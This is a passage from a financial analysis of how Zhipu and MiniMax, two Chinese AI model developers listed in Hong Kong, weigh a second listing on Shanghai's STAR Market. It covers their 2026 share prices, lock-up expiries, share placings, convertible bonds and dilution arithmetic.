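Zhipu's shares became eligible for Stock Connect on 8 June, a week after its board approved the A-share plan, so mainland investors could buy them before a Shanghai listing.

MiniMax's unequal voting rights delayed its entry. Companies with such rights must have traded in Hong Kong for six months plus 20 trading days. They also need an average market value of at least HK$20 billion and total trading of at least HK$6 billion over roughly the previous six months. MiniMax was easily large enough, and its waiting period ended on 6 August. It could have joined soon afterwards, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

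A Shanghai listing would change less for individuals than "access to retail investors" suggests. Stock Connect and the STAR Market have had the same 500,000-yuan threshold, so people who can buy shares through one can usually buy them through the other. Shanghai would be more convenient for them because they would avoid exposure to the Hong Kong dollar and could subscribe to the offering itself. Individuals below the threshold would still have to invest through a fund.

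Institutions would gain more, because funds that track STAR Market indexes, or whose rules limit them to mainland shares, can't buy Zhipu in Hong Kong. Bankers quoted by 上海证券报 also mentioned the national social security fund, government industrial funds and large companies, which they considered patient investors. They thought a company with both listings could draw on international money in Hong Kong and industrial money on the mainland.

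In early July, Zhipu announced that the holders of about 70% of its cornerstone shares intended to keep them for the long term. These holders included national and local government funds and the industrial funds of state-owned companies, according to 배. State investors could evidently buy shares in Hong Kong, but doing so requires foreign currency and often official approval. A Shanghai listing would let many more of them invest in yuan.

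Yuan would also suit Zhipu, which spends and has borrowed mostly in that currency. Yuan would suit MiniMax less, because it made 61% of its sales outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. That share was down from 72% a year earlier, as its mainland business grew faster.

### Government policy and American capital

China Daily reported that Beijing increasingly treats large models as a strategic technology comparable to semiconductors. DIGITIMES called the June extension of the fifth listing standard to large-model developers a major policy boost. According to the bankers in 上海证券报, such a policy might matter because if a stock market demands profits or steady revenue, a developer has to cut research to meet the test or raise money elsewhere.

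The June guidelines can't have prompted either company to seek a mainland listing, because both had registered for tutoring before the exchange published them. The broader policy change is a more plausible influence. Zhipu first registered in April 2025, soon after the CSRC announced it would resume using the fifth standard. According to a summary Caixin published with its report on Zhipu's Hong Kong debut, the company turned to Hong Kong after the CSRC didn't respond to its A-share proposal.

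If that account is right, Zhipu originally preferred Shanghai to Hong Kong, and its 2026 plan revived that idea. Zhipu wanted a mainland listing nine months before it listed in Hong Kong, so the later rise in its Hong Kong share price can't have been the original motive. The rise may have made the plan more attractive, and it certainly allowed Zhipu to consider raising more money.

There is no public evidence that officials asked either company to list on the mainland. Officials would have had reasons to want the listings, which would give mainland investors a share in the industry's profits and make important developers less dependent on foreign money.

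American restrictions had already made some of that foreign money harder to get. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred American investors from some deals with Chinese AI developers and required them to report others. Which rule applies depends on how much computing power the developer used to train its AI system and what the system is for. The US government also added Zhipu to its Entity List that month. The listing restricts sales of American technology to the company but does not itself ban investment in it.

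The Treasury rules exempt shares that trade on an exchange, which gave Chinese developers a reason to go public. A Hong Kong listing qualifies as well as a Shanghai one, and American investors can buy shares in Hong Kong much more easily. A Shanghai listing would mainly help if the US government removed the exemption. Prices in Hong Kong could then fall sharply, but a company with mainland shareholders could still raise money on the mainland. That is a sensible precaution, but neither company has given it as a reason.

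### The case against a second listing

Zhipu's shares initially fell 7%, to HK$1,363, on 2 June, the day after the board approved the plan. Stockopedia's *Zhipu AI Hong Kong shares fall on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing plan* attributed the fall to fear of dilution, meaning that each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company.

Dilution can hardly justify a fall of that size. At HK$1,363 a share, Zhipu could have raised 15 billion yuan by issuing new shares equal to less than 3% of the enlarged company. Existing shareholders would have owned slightly less of a company with much more cash. Yet Zhipu's market value fell by about HK$46 billion that day, more than twice the amount it wanted to raise. Shareholders may have worried more that Zhipu would keep coming back for money, or that its managers thought the share price was high and wanted to sell before it fell.

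A second listing also brings lasting obligations. Companies on the Hong Kong exchange's main board must publish results twice a year, while mainland-listed companies must also report after the first and third quarters. Zhipu and MiniMax would have to satisfy two regulators and release important news in both markets at the same time. Because their margins can halve in six months, quarterly reports could make their share prices even less stable.

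The review may require awkward disclosures. TMTPost expected the exchange to ask MiniMax how its models relate to foreign open-source ones and whether it can keep getting enough chips, which it buys mainly from the American company Nvidia. Competitors and the American officials who enforce export controls would read the answers.

In an internal letter on 31 December 2025, eight days before Zhipu's debut, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin argued that private markets were still a more efficient source of money for AI start-ups than public ones. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had just raised more than US$500 million and held over 10 billion yuan in cash, according to Caixin.

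Yang had a good case at the time. Moonshot had more than four times as much cash as Zhipu. It had raised about 3.5 billion yuan in its latest round, not far short of the 4.5 billion Zhipu was about to raise in Hong Kong, and had not needed to publish a prospectus or answer to thousands of shareholders.

Private funding has drawbacks, however. Zhipu's early investors could demand their money back in some circumstances, and its accounts showed that it owed them 10 billion yuan at the end of 2025. They lost that right when the company listed. The rise in Zhipu's shares from their offer price then weakened Yang's argument further, since the company's July share sale raised almost eight times as much as Moonshot's round.

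Yang was advising against listing at all, but by May 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax already had the costs and scrutiny of a public company. They had to decide whether a Shanghai listing was worth the extra trouble when they could sell more shares in Hong Kong within days.

### Whether MiniMax was following Zhipu

Zhipu moved first at every stage. It had been pursuing a mainland listing for more than a year when MiniMax signed with CITIC Securities, and there is no sign that MiniMax had tried before. MiniMax signed three days before Zhipu's board vote, so it was not reacting to the vote, but it had known about Zhipu's plans since February at the latest.

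MiniMax also had a competitive reason not to wait. Zhipu was already worth more than twice as much, and a successful Shanghai offering would have given Zhipu another 15 billion yuan to spend on computing and researchers. Signing a tutoring agreement cost MiniMax little and committed it to nothing. Its slow progress afterwards suggests that it was more likely keeping the option of a listing open than urgently in need of money.

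Still, MiniMax had reasons to consider Shanghai even without Zhipu's application. Its research costs had more than doubled, its Hong Kong shares were falling, and the CSRC had opened the fifth standard to AI companies in 2025. Other technology companies listed in Hong Kong, such as the robot maker Dobot, were seeking mainland listings around the same time. These shared conditions probably explain why MiniMax wanted the option of a Shanghai listing, and Zhipu's example may explain why it acted in May.

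## Share prices and fundraising after May

Zhipu's shares nearly doubled in the three weeks after 29 May, then fell more than 80% from their peak by mid-October. MiniMax's shares fell below their January offer price before buyers returned in December because of a new model. During this period, both companies sold new shares and bonds in Hong Kong, and Zhipu raised about four times as much there as it was seeking in Shanghai.

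| Date in 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, close | about HK$1,465 | HK$708 |
| 5 June, close | HK$1,297 | HK$553 |
| 12 June, close | HK$1,097 | – |
| 18 June, close | HK$2,094 | – |
| 22 June, day's high | HK$2,980 | – |
| 7 July, close | about HK$1,600 | HK$323.80 |
| 8 July, close | about HK$1,825 | – |
| 9 July, close | – | HK$297.40 |
| 16 October | HK$524.50 | – |
| 20 October, during the day | – | HK$168.30 |
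| 2 December, close | – | about HK$111 |
| 4 December, close | – | about HK$156 |
| 7 December, midday | – | HK$175.20 |

The approximate prices are calculated from percentage changes in news reports. For example, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) reports that MiniMax was up more than 12% at HK$175.20 on 7 December, so it must have closed at about HK$156 on the previous trading day.

### June: one share recovers and the other does not

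MiniMax fell almost 16% on 1 June, the first trading day after it announced its Shanghai plan, Liu reported. On 5 June it fell another 17% and Zhipu fell 9%. TMTPost attributed the 5 June falls to strong American jobs figures and a worldwide sell-off of expensive technology shares. The jobs figures can't explain that day's trading in Hong Kong, because the US government publishes them after the market there has closed. There was a sell-off, and South Korea's main index fell 5.5% that day, but the Hang Seng Tech Index lost only 1.75%, so most of the fall in the two AI developers' shares had some other cause.

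Both companies' shares nearly halved in the two weeks to 12 June, according to 财新网. For Zhipu, that fall is measured from the intraday high on 29 May; between the closes on 29 May and 12 June, the shares fell 31%. Both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, but purchases by index funds did not stop the decline.

Zhipu's shares then recovered quickly, closing up more than 32% on 15 June, as users gained full access to its new model, GLM-5.2. They rose 12.6% on 17 June, when Zhipu let anyone download the model, and 26.1% the next day, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) reports that they climbed as much as 42% to HK$2,980 on the morning of 22 June. At that price the company was worth about HK$1.33 trillion, 2.7 times its value ten days earlier.

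Zhipu's tutoring acceptance and the new Shanghai guidelines for AI developers also became public on 17 June and may have helped the rally. The new model better explains the start of the rally, because the 32% jump came two days earlier.

Zhipu was down more than 15% at one point the day after the peak, and by 7 July it was back at about HK$1,600, roughly its price on 29 May. MiniMax had lost 61% over the same period. The gap between the two companies' market values had grown from almost nothing at their listings to more than HK$600 billion, according to the TMTPost article *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了*.

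### The July lock-up expiries

The lock-ups from the January offerings ended on 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax. They released very different numbers of shares.

Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors became free to sell about 25.7 million shares, just under 6% of the company. TMTPost's June article gave the number as 11,985,900. The largest cornerstone investor, JSC International Investment Fund, held that many shares by itself, so the article probably left out the other ten.

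At MiniMax, many pre-listing investors could also sell. The release covered 107.4 million shares, or 34% of the company, according to the June article, and about 45% according to 钛媒体. MiniMax's cornerstone investors held only about 16.5 million of the released shares.

This difference is largely due to where the companies are incorporated. Mainland rules barred Zhipu's early backers from selling shares for one year, until January 2027, while most of MiniMax's early backers faced only the shorter lock-ups they had agreed to.

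| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Free float before expiry | about 17 million shares | about 17 million shares |
| Shares released in July | about 26 million | 107 million to 141 million |
| Free float afterwards | about 43 million shares | 125 million to 158 million shares |
| Increase | 2.5 times | 7 to 9 times |

A share price can fall well before a lock-up ends, because investors know the date and expect selling. Suppose a share trades at HK$100 in early June, and investors expect it to fall to HK$80 when the lock-up expires in July. Holders of tradable shares will want to sell before then, and buyers can save money by waiting, so the price starts to fall in June. If investors have guessed correctly, the price may barely move on the expiry date, and if they have been too pessimistic, it can rise.

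Zhipu's cornerstone investors promised to keep about 70% of their shares. The promise wasn't legally binding, but it seems to have removed much of the expected selling, and Zhipu's shares rose more than 18% at one point on 8 July.

MiniMax's shareholders had stronger reasons to sell. An experienced private-market investor told TMTPost that financial investors are the most eager to sell and face the fewest restrictions. Many of MiniMax's early backers had also paid far less than the offer price, so they could make a large profit even after the share price had fallen by three-quarters from its March peak. MiniMax's shares fell 8% between the close on 7 July and that on 9 July, the day its lock-ups ended.

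钛媒体 compared MiniMax with SenseTime, the AI company where MiniMax's founder used to work. In June 2022, lock-ups on about 73% of SenseTime's shares expired. Managers promised that day to keep some of their own shares for longer, but the price still closed down 47%, below its offer price for the first time. The expiry date had been public for months, so the fall shows that investors do not always allow for an expiry in advance. MiniMax's shares fell much less on the day its lock-ups expired, which suggests that its investors had allowed for the expiry more, though fewer of its shares were involved.

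### Other explanations for the gap

The lock-ups could explain MiniMax's steep fall in June, but not why the two companies' share prices began to diverge in March. The 2025 accounts can't explain that either, because MiniMax grew faster and doubled its gross margin to 25%, while Zhipu's fell from 56% to 41%.

JPMorgan published a note on 2 July after talking to American investors. According to 钛媒体's summary, many of them preferred Zhipu to MiniMax and had become more interested in whether the companies' business would last than in whose model was better. They wanted proof, with dates, that spending would turn into revenue, and they credited Zhipu with being able to raise both prices and capital.

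MiniMax drew the most negative reactions of the companies discussed. Investors mentioned a failed price increase, the low prices DeepSeek set for the whole industry, and Zhipu's greater access to money. They also doubted that MiniMax's shares would stay expensive once investors could trade more of them.

MiniMax raised its prices sharply with a new model around 1 June, then cut them sharply in October when it released its next text model. The cut supports the view that the increase had failed. Zhipu's price increases in the first quarter had succeeded, so pricing power is a better explanation than any difference in the companies' accounts.

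However, JPMorgan's note records opinions from after most of the fall, and investors often find reasons to dislike a share that has already lost value. The failed price increase, the approaching lock-up expiry and Zhipu's new model also came within about six weeks of each other, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the gap.

### From July to December

The gap in market value then narrowed because Zhipu's shares fell faster than MiniMax's. Zhipu's shares fell about 71% between 8 July and 16 October, from roughly HK$1,825 to HK$524.50, while MiniMax's fell 43% between 9 July and their October low. Zhipu was worth seven times as much as MiniMax on 7 July and a little over four times as much by mid-October.

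A more likely explanation is that Zhipu's shares had become much less scarce. If investors had preferred its business, the shares should have held up better. The lock-up expiry and the sales of new shares described below raised Zhipu's free float from about 17 million to 85 million shares, or from 4% to 17% of the company. JPMorgan had also warned in July that Chinese AI shares would lose some scarcity value as investors became able to buy into other developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

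A one-year ban on selling about 178 million Zhipu H shares that existed before its January offering ends in January 2027. That is twice the number that can trade now. Some owners may face other restrictions or choose not to sell, but investors who expect a large sale have a reason to wait until it is over before buying. The approaching end of the ban may already have lowered the price in the autumn.

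The shares remained volatile after the free float grew. Zhipu released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Zhipu's shares were down more than 11% at one point on 25 November and up more than 12% the next morning, according to headlines listed with 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. On 27 November both companies' shares were up more than 20% at one point. Similar jumps in the summer, including one of nearly 30% for Zhipu on 21 July, had not stopped the decline.

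By 2 December MiniMax's shares had fallen to about HK$111, a third below their offer price and 92% below their March record. They rose more than 19% the next day, according to *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (马, 2026). On 4 December they were up 48% at one point, according to *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (每日经济新闻, 2026). They reached nearly HK$200 that morning, then fell by about a fifth to close 17% up on the day.

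每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) attributed the rise to M4, a model MiniMax released on 3 December. M4 can run on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, although MiniMax did not train it on them. That could reduce the company's need for American chips. MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December. Index funds usually buy a new member's shares just before the change takes effect, so they may have added to demand on 4 December.

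Zhipu gained much less from the excitement. Its shares rose a little over 3% on 3 December and a little over 2% on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026) and the previous day's market report. They had been up about 20% on the morning of 4 December.

### New shares within days

Both companies raised more money from Hong Kong investors as soon as the lock-ups ended. They used placings, in which a listed company sells new shares to selected investors, usually overnight and at a discount. Hong Kong's rules let shareholders give directors a general mandate each year to issue up to 20% more shares. A placing within this limit needs no prospectus or further shareholder vote, so a company can agree to the sale before the market opens and have the money within a week.

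| Deal | Completed | Terms | Money raised, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu placing | July | 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 | HK$31.41 billion |
| MiniMax placing | 14 July | 35.6 million shares at HK$268 | HK$9.54 billion |
| MiniMax convertible bonds | 16 July | Convertible at HK$335 | HK$6.5 billion |
| Zhipu placing | 16 September | 21.965 million shares at HK$714 | HK$15.68 billion |
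| Zhipu convertible bonds | 18 September | Convertible at HK$892.50 | 20.14 billion yuan (about HK$23.5 billion) |

Zhipu launched its first placing on 9 July, one day after its lock-ups ended. The price was 13% below the previous close, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 9% that morning, although a discounted sale normally pulls the market price down toward the placing price. They may have risen because the sale showed that large investors would buy more than HK$31 billion of stock. Linklaters, which advised Zhipu, called the placing by far the largest such fundraising in Asia's technology and AI sector that year.

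The share sale cost existing shareholders little. The new shares equalled 4.4% of those already in issue, and the discount cost existing owners about HK$10 a share, or 0.6%. By mid-October, the shares that the new investors had bought for HK$31.4 billion were worth about HK$10.4 billion.

MiniMax announced its own share placing and bond sale before trading on 10 July, the day after its lock-ups ended. The placing price was 9.9% below the last close and 19.5% below the average of the last five closes, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026). MiniMax planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure, model research, selling its products abroad and general needs. After costs, the shares and bonds together raised about HK$15.9 billion, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026).

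Because its share price was low, MiniMax had to issue a larger proportion of new shares to raise money. It increased its number of shares by 11.4% to raise HK$9.5 billion. The day before, Zhipu had raised more than three times as much with an increase of 4.4%.

Zhipu sold new shares again in September, at less than half of July's price, and also issued convertible bonds. 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reported that at least six investors bought the shares and that none became a major shareholder. The share sale and the bonds together raised about HK$39 billion, more than the July placing.

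MiniMax does not appear to have sold any more shares or bonds since July. It had promised not to issue more for 60 days after the placing, except to staff. Its monthly return for September lists only 3,244,875 new shares, all for its staff incentive plan, and its October return lists none. Its reported market value of HK$61.8 billion on 7 December implies that the number of shares had not changed since the end of October.

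MiniMax could not raise much more in this way without its shareholders' approval. The limit is 20% of its earlier share total, or about 63 million shares, and the July shares and those it would issue for the bonds come to 55 million. At HK$156 a share, the remaining 8 million or so would raise only about HK$1.2 billion.

### What happens if the bonds do not convert

Zhipu's convertible bonds are loans that pay no interest and fall due in 2027. Holders can take their money back then or exchange the bonds for Zhipu shares at HK$892.50 each, 25% above the price of the shares Zhipu placed that month. Bonds worth 1 million yuan convert into about 1,309 shares.

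At HK$892.50, those shares are worth the same as the 1 million yuan repayment. At HK$1,200 they would be worth about 1.34 million yuan, so the holder would make a profit of about a third by converting. At the mid-October price of HK$524.50 they were worth only about 590,000 yuan, so a holder would do better to wait for the repayment.

If the share price stays below HK$892.50, the holder avoids the losses of ordinary shareholders but earns no interest on the loan. If a similar bond without the conversion right paid 4% a year, the holder would give up 40,000 yuan of interest a year on each million yuan lent. The more serious risk is that Zhipu, which was losing about 2 billion yuan every six months, cannot repay the loan.

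Zhipu would have to repay 20.14 billion yuan in cash if its bonds don't convert into shares. It could use its savings, borrow again or sell shares at a low price. At HK$524.50 a share, it would have to sell about 45 million shares to cover the debt. Conversion would clear the debt and require only about 26.4 million new shares, or 5.1% of the enlarged company.

For now, Zhipu has enough cash to repay its bonds, which fall due in 2027. It had 3.99 billion yuan at the end of June, and its deals since then have brought in about 60 billion. If it kept using cash at the rate of early 2026, it could repay the bonds at the end of 2027 and have more than 30 billion yuan left. But it raised the money to spend more on computing and models, so it will probably have less left than that. The repayment also limits how much of the new cash Zhipu can commit to long projects.

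MiniMax is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Conversion would be worthwhile only if its share price reached HK$335, more than twice the close on 4 December. If it doesn't, MiniMax will owe HK$6.5 billion (about US$830 million) in 2027. It had US$1.32 billion in cash before the July deals and raised about US$2 billion more from them, so it too can pay unless its spending grows very quickly.

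Neither company's bonds have started to convert. All of Zhipu's bonds were outstanding at the end of November, according to *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, and all of MiniMax's were outstanding at the end of October.

### How much of Zhipu 15 billion yuan would buy

Zhipu's three deals in July and September raised about 61 billion yuan, four times the 15 billion yuan target for its Shanghai listing. Excluding the bonds, which it may have to repay, it raised about 40 billion yuan, well over twice the target. MiniMax's July deals raised the equivalent of 13.8 billion yuan, of which 5.6 billion was debt.

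At 0.86 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar, the 15 billion yuan is about HK$17.4 billion. Dividing that by the share price gives the number of new shares, and dividing that number by the total number of shares after the issue gives the fraction of the company they represent.

| Share price | New shares needed | Shares before the issue | New shares' part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$1,595, the close on 29 May | 10.9 million | 445.8 million | 2.4% |
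| HK$714, the September placing price | 24.4 million | 487.6 million | 4.8% |
| HK$524.50, in mid-October | 33.3 million | 487.6 million | 6.4% |

A shareholder who owned 1% of Zhipu in June and has not traded since now owns 0.91%, because of the July and September placings. A Shanghai issue at HK$714 would reduce the stake to 0.87%, or to 0.83% if the bonds also converted.

Issuing new shares reduces existing owners' percentage of the company but doesn't in itself reduce the value of their shares. At HK$714 a share, Zhipu's 487.6 million shares are worth HK$348 billion. If it sells 24.4 million more at that price, the HK$17.4 billion it raises brings its value to about HK$365.5 billion, which is still HK$714 for each of the 512 million shares. Existing owners lose money if the company sells below the market price or spends the proceeds badly. They also lose an opportunity if it sells at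 HK$714 when it could have sold at HK$1,595, because it must then issue more than twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

If MiniMax also wanted to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, it would have needed to sell about 21 million shares at its 29 May price, or 6% of the enlarged company. At the 4 December closing price, it would have to sell about 112 million, or 24%. Shareholders would be hard to persuade, so MiniMax would probably have to raise less or wait for a higher price.

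### What Shanghai still offers

Zhipu no longer needs a Shanghai listing to fund its next year or two of research. It has shown it can raise more than the whole Shanghai target in a few days, without months of questions from an exchange. If money were its only reason for listing there, it would have a good case for dropping the plan, especially at the autumn share price.

Selling new shares would still help, because Zhipu would not have to repay the 15 billion yuan raised, which would equal three-quarters of the debt due in 2027. Zhipu did not list debt repayment among its planned uses for the proceeds, but using them for research would let it keep more of its existing cash for the bonds. The timing might be tight, since even a quick review starting in December would not lead to trading before about mid-May.

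Hong Kong investors may also be less willing to buy the next time Zhipu sells shares. Those who bought in the July placing had lost two-thirds of their money by mid-October, and those who bought in September had lost more than a quarter. A Shanghai listing would give Zhipu access to mainland funds that could not take part in those placings and so did not lose money on them.

Holders of Zhipu's unlisted shares still have no market for them after the Hong Kong deals. Giving them one is now a stronger reason for the Shanghai listing than raising 15 billion yuan, because even at the mid-October price the unlisted shares were worth nearly seven times that amount.

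The money from a Shanghai listing matters more to MiniMax than to Zhipu, because MiniMax has raised far less since July and has used most of its authority to issue shares quickly. Even at its December low, MiniMax was worth about 34 billion yuan, above the 20 billion yuan minimum in the easier test for offshore companies, so it can still use that test. But after the fall in its share price, it would have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount. MiniMax has no urgent need for cash and is still in pre-listing tutoring, so it can wait to see whether the M4 rally lasts before deciding how much to raise.
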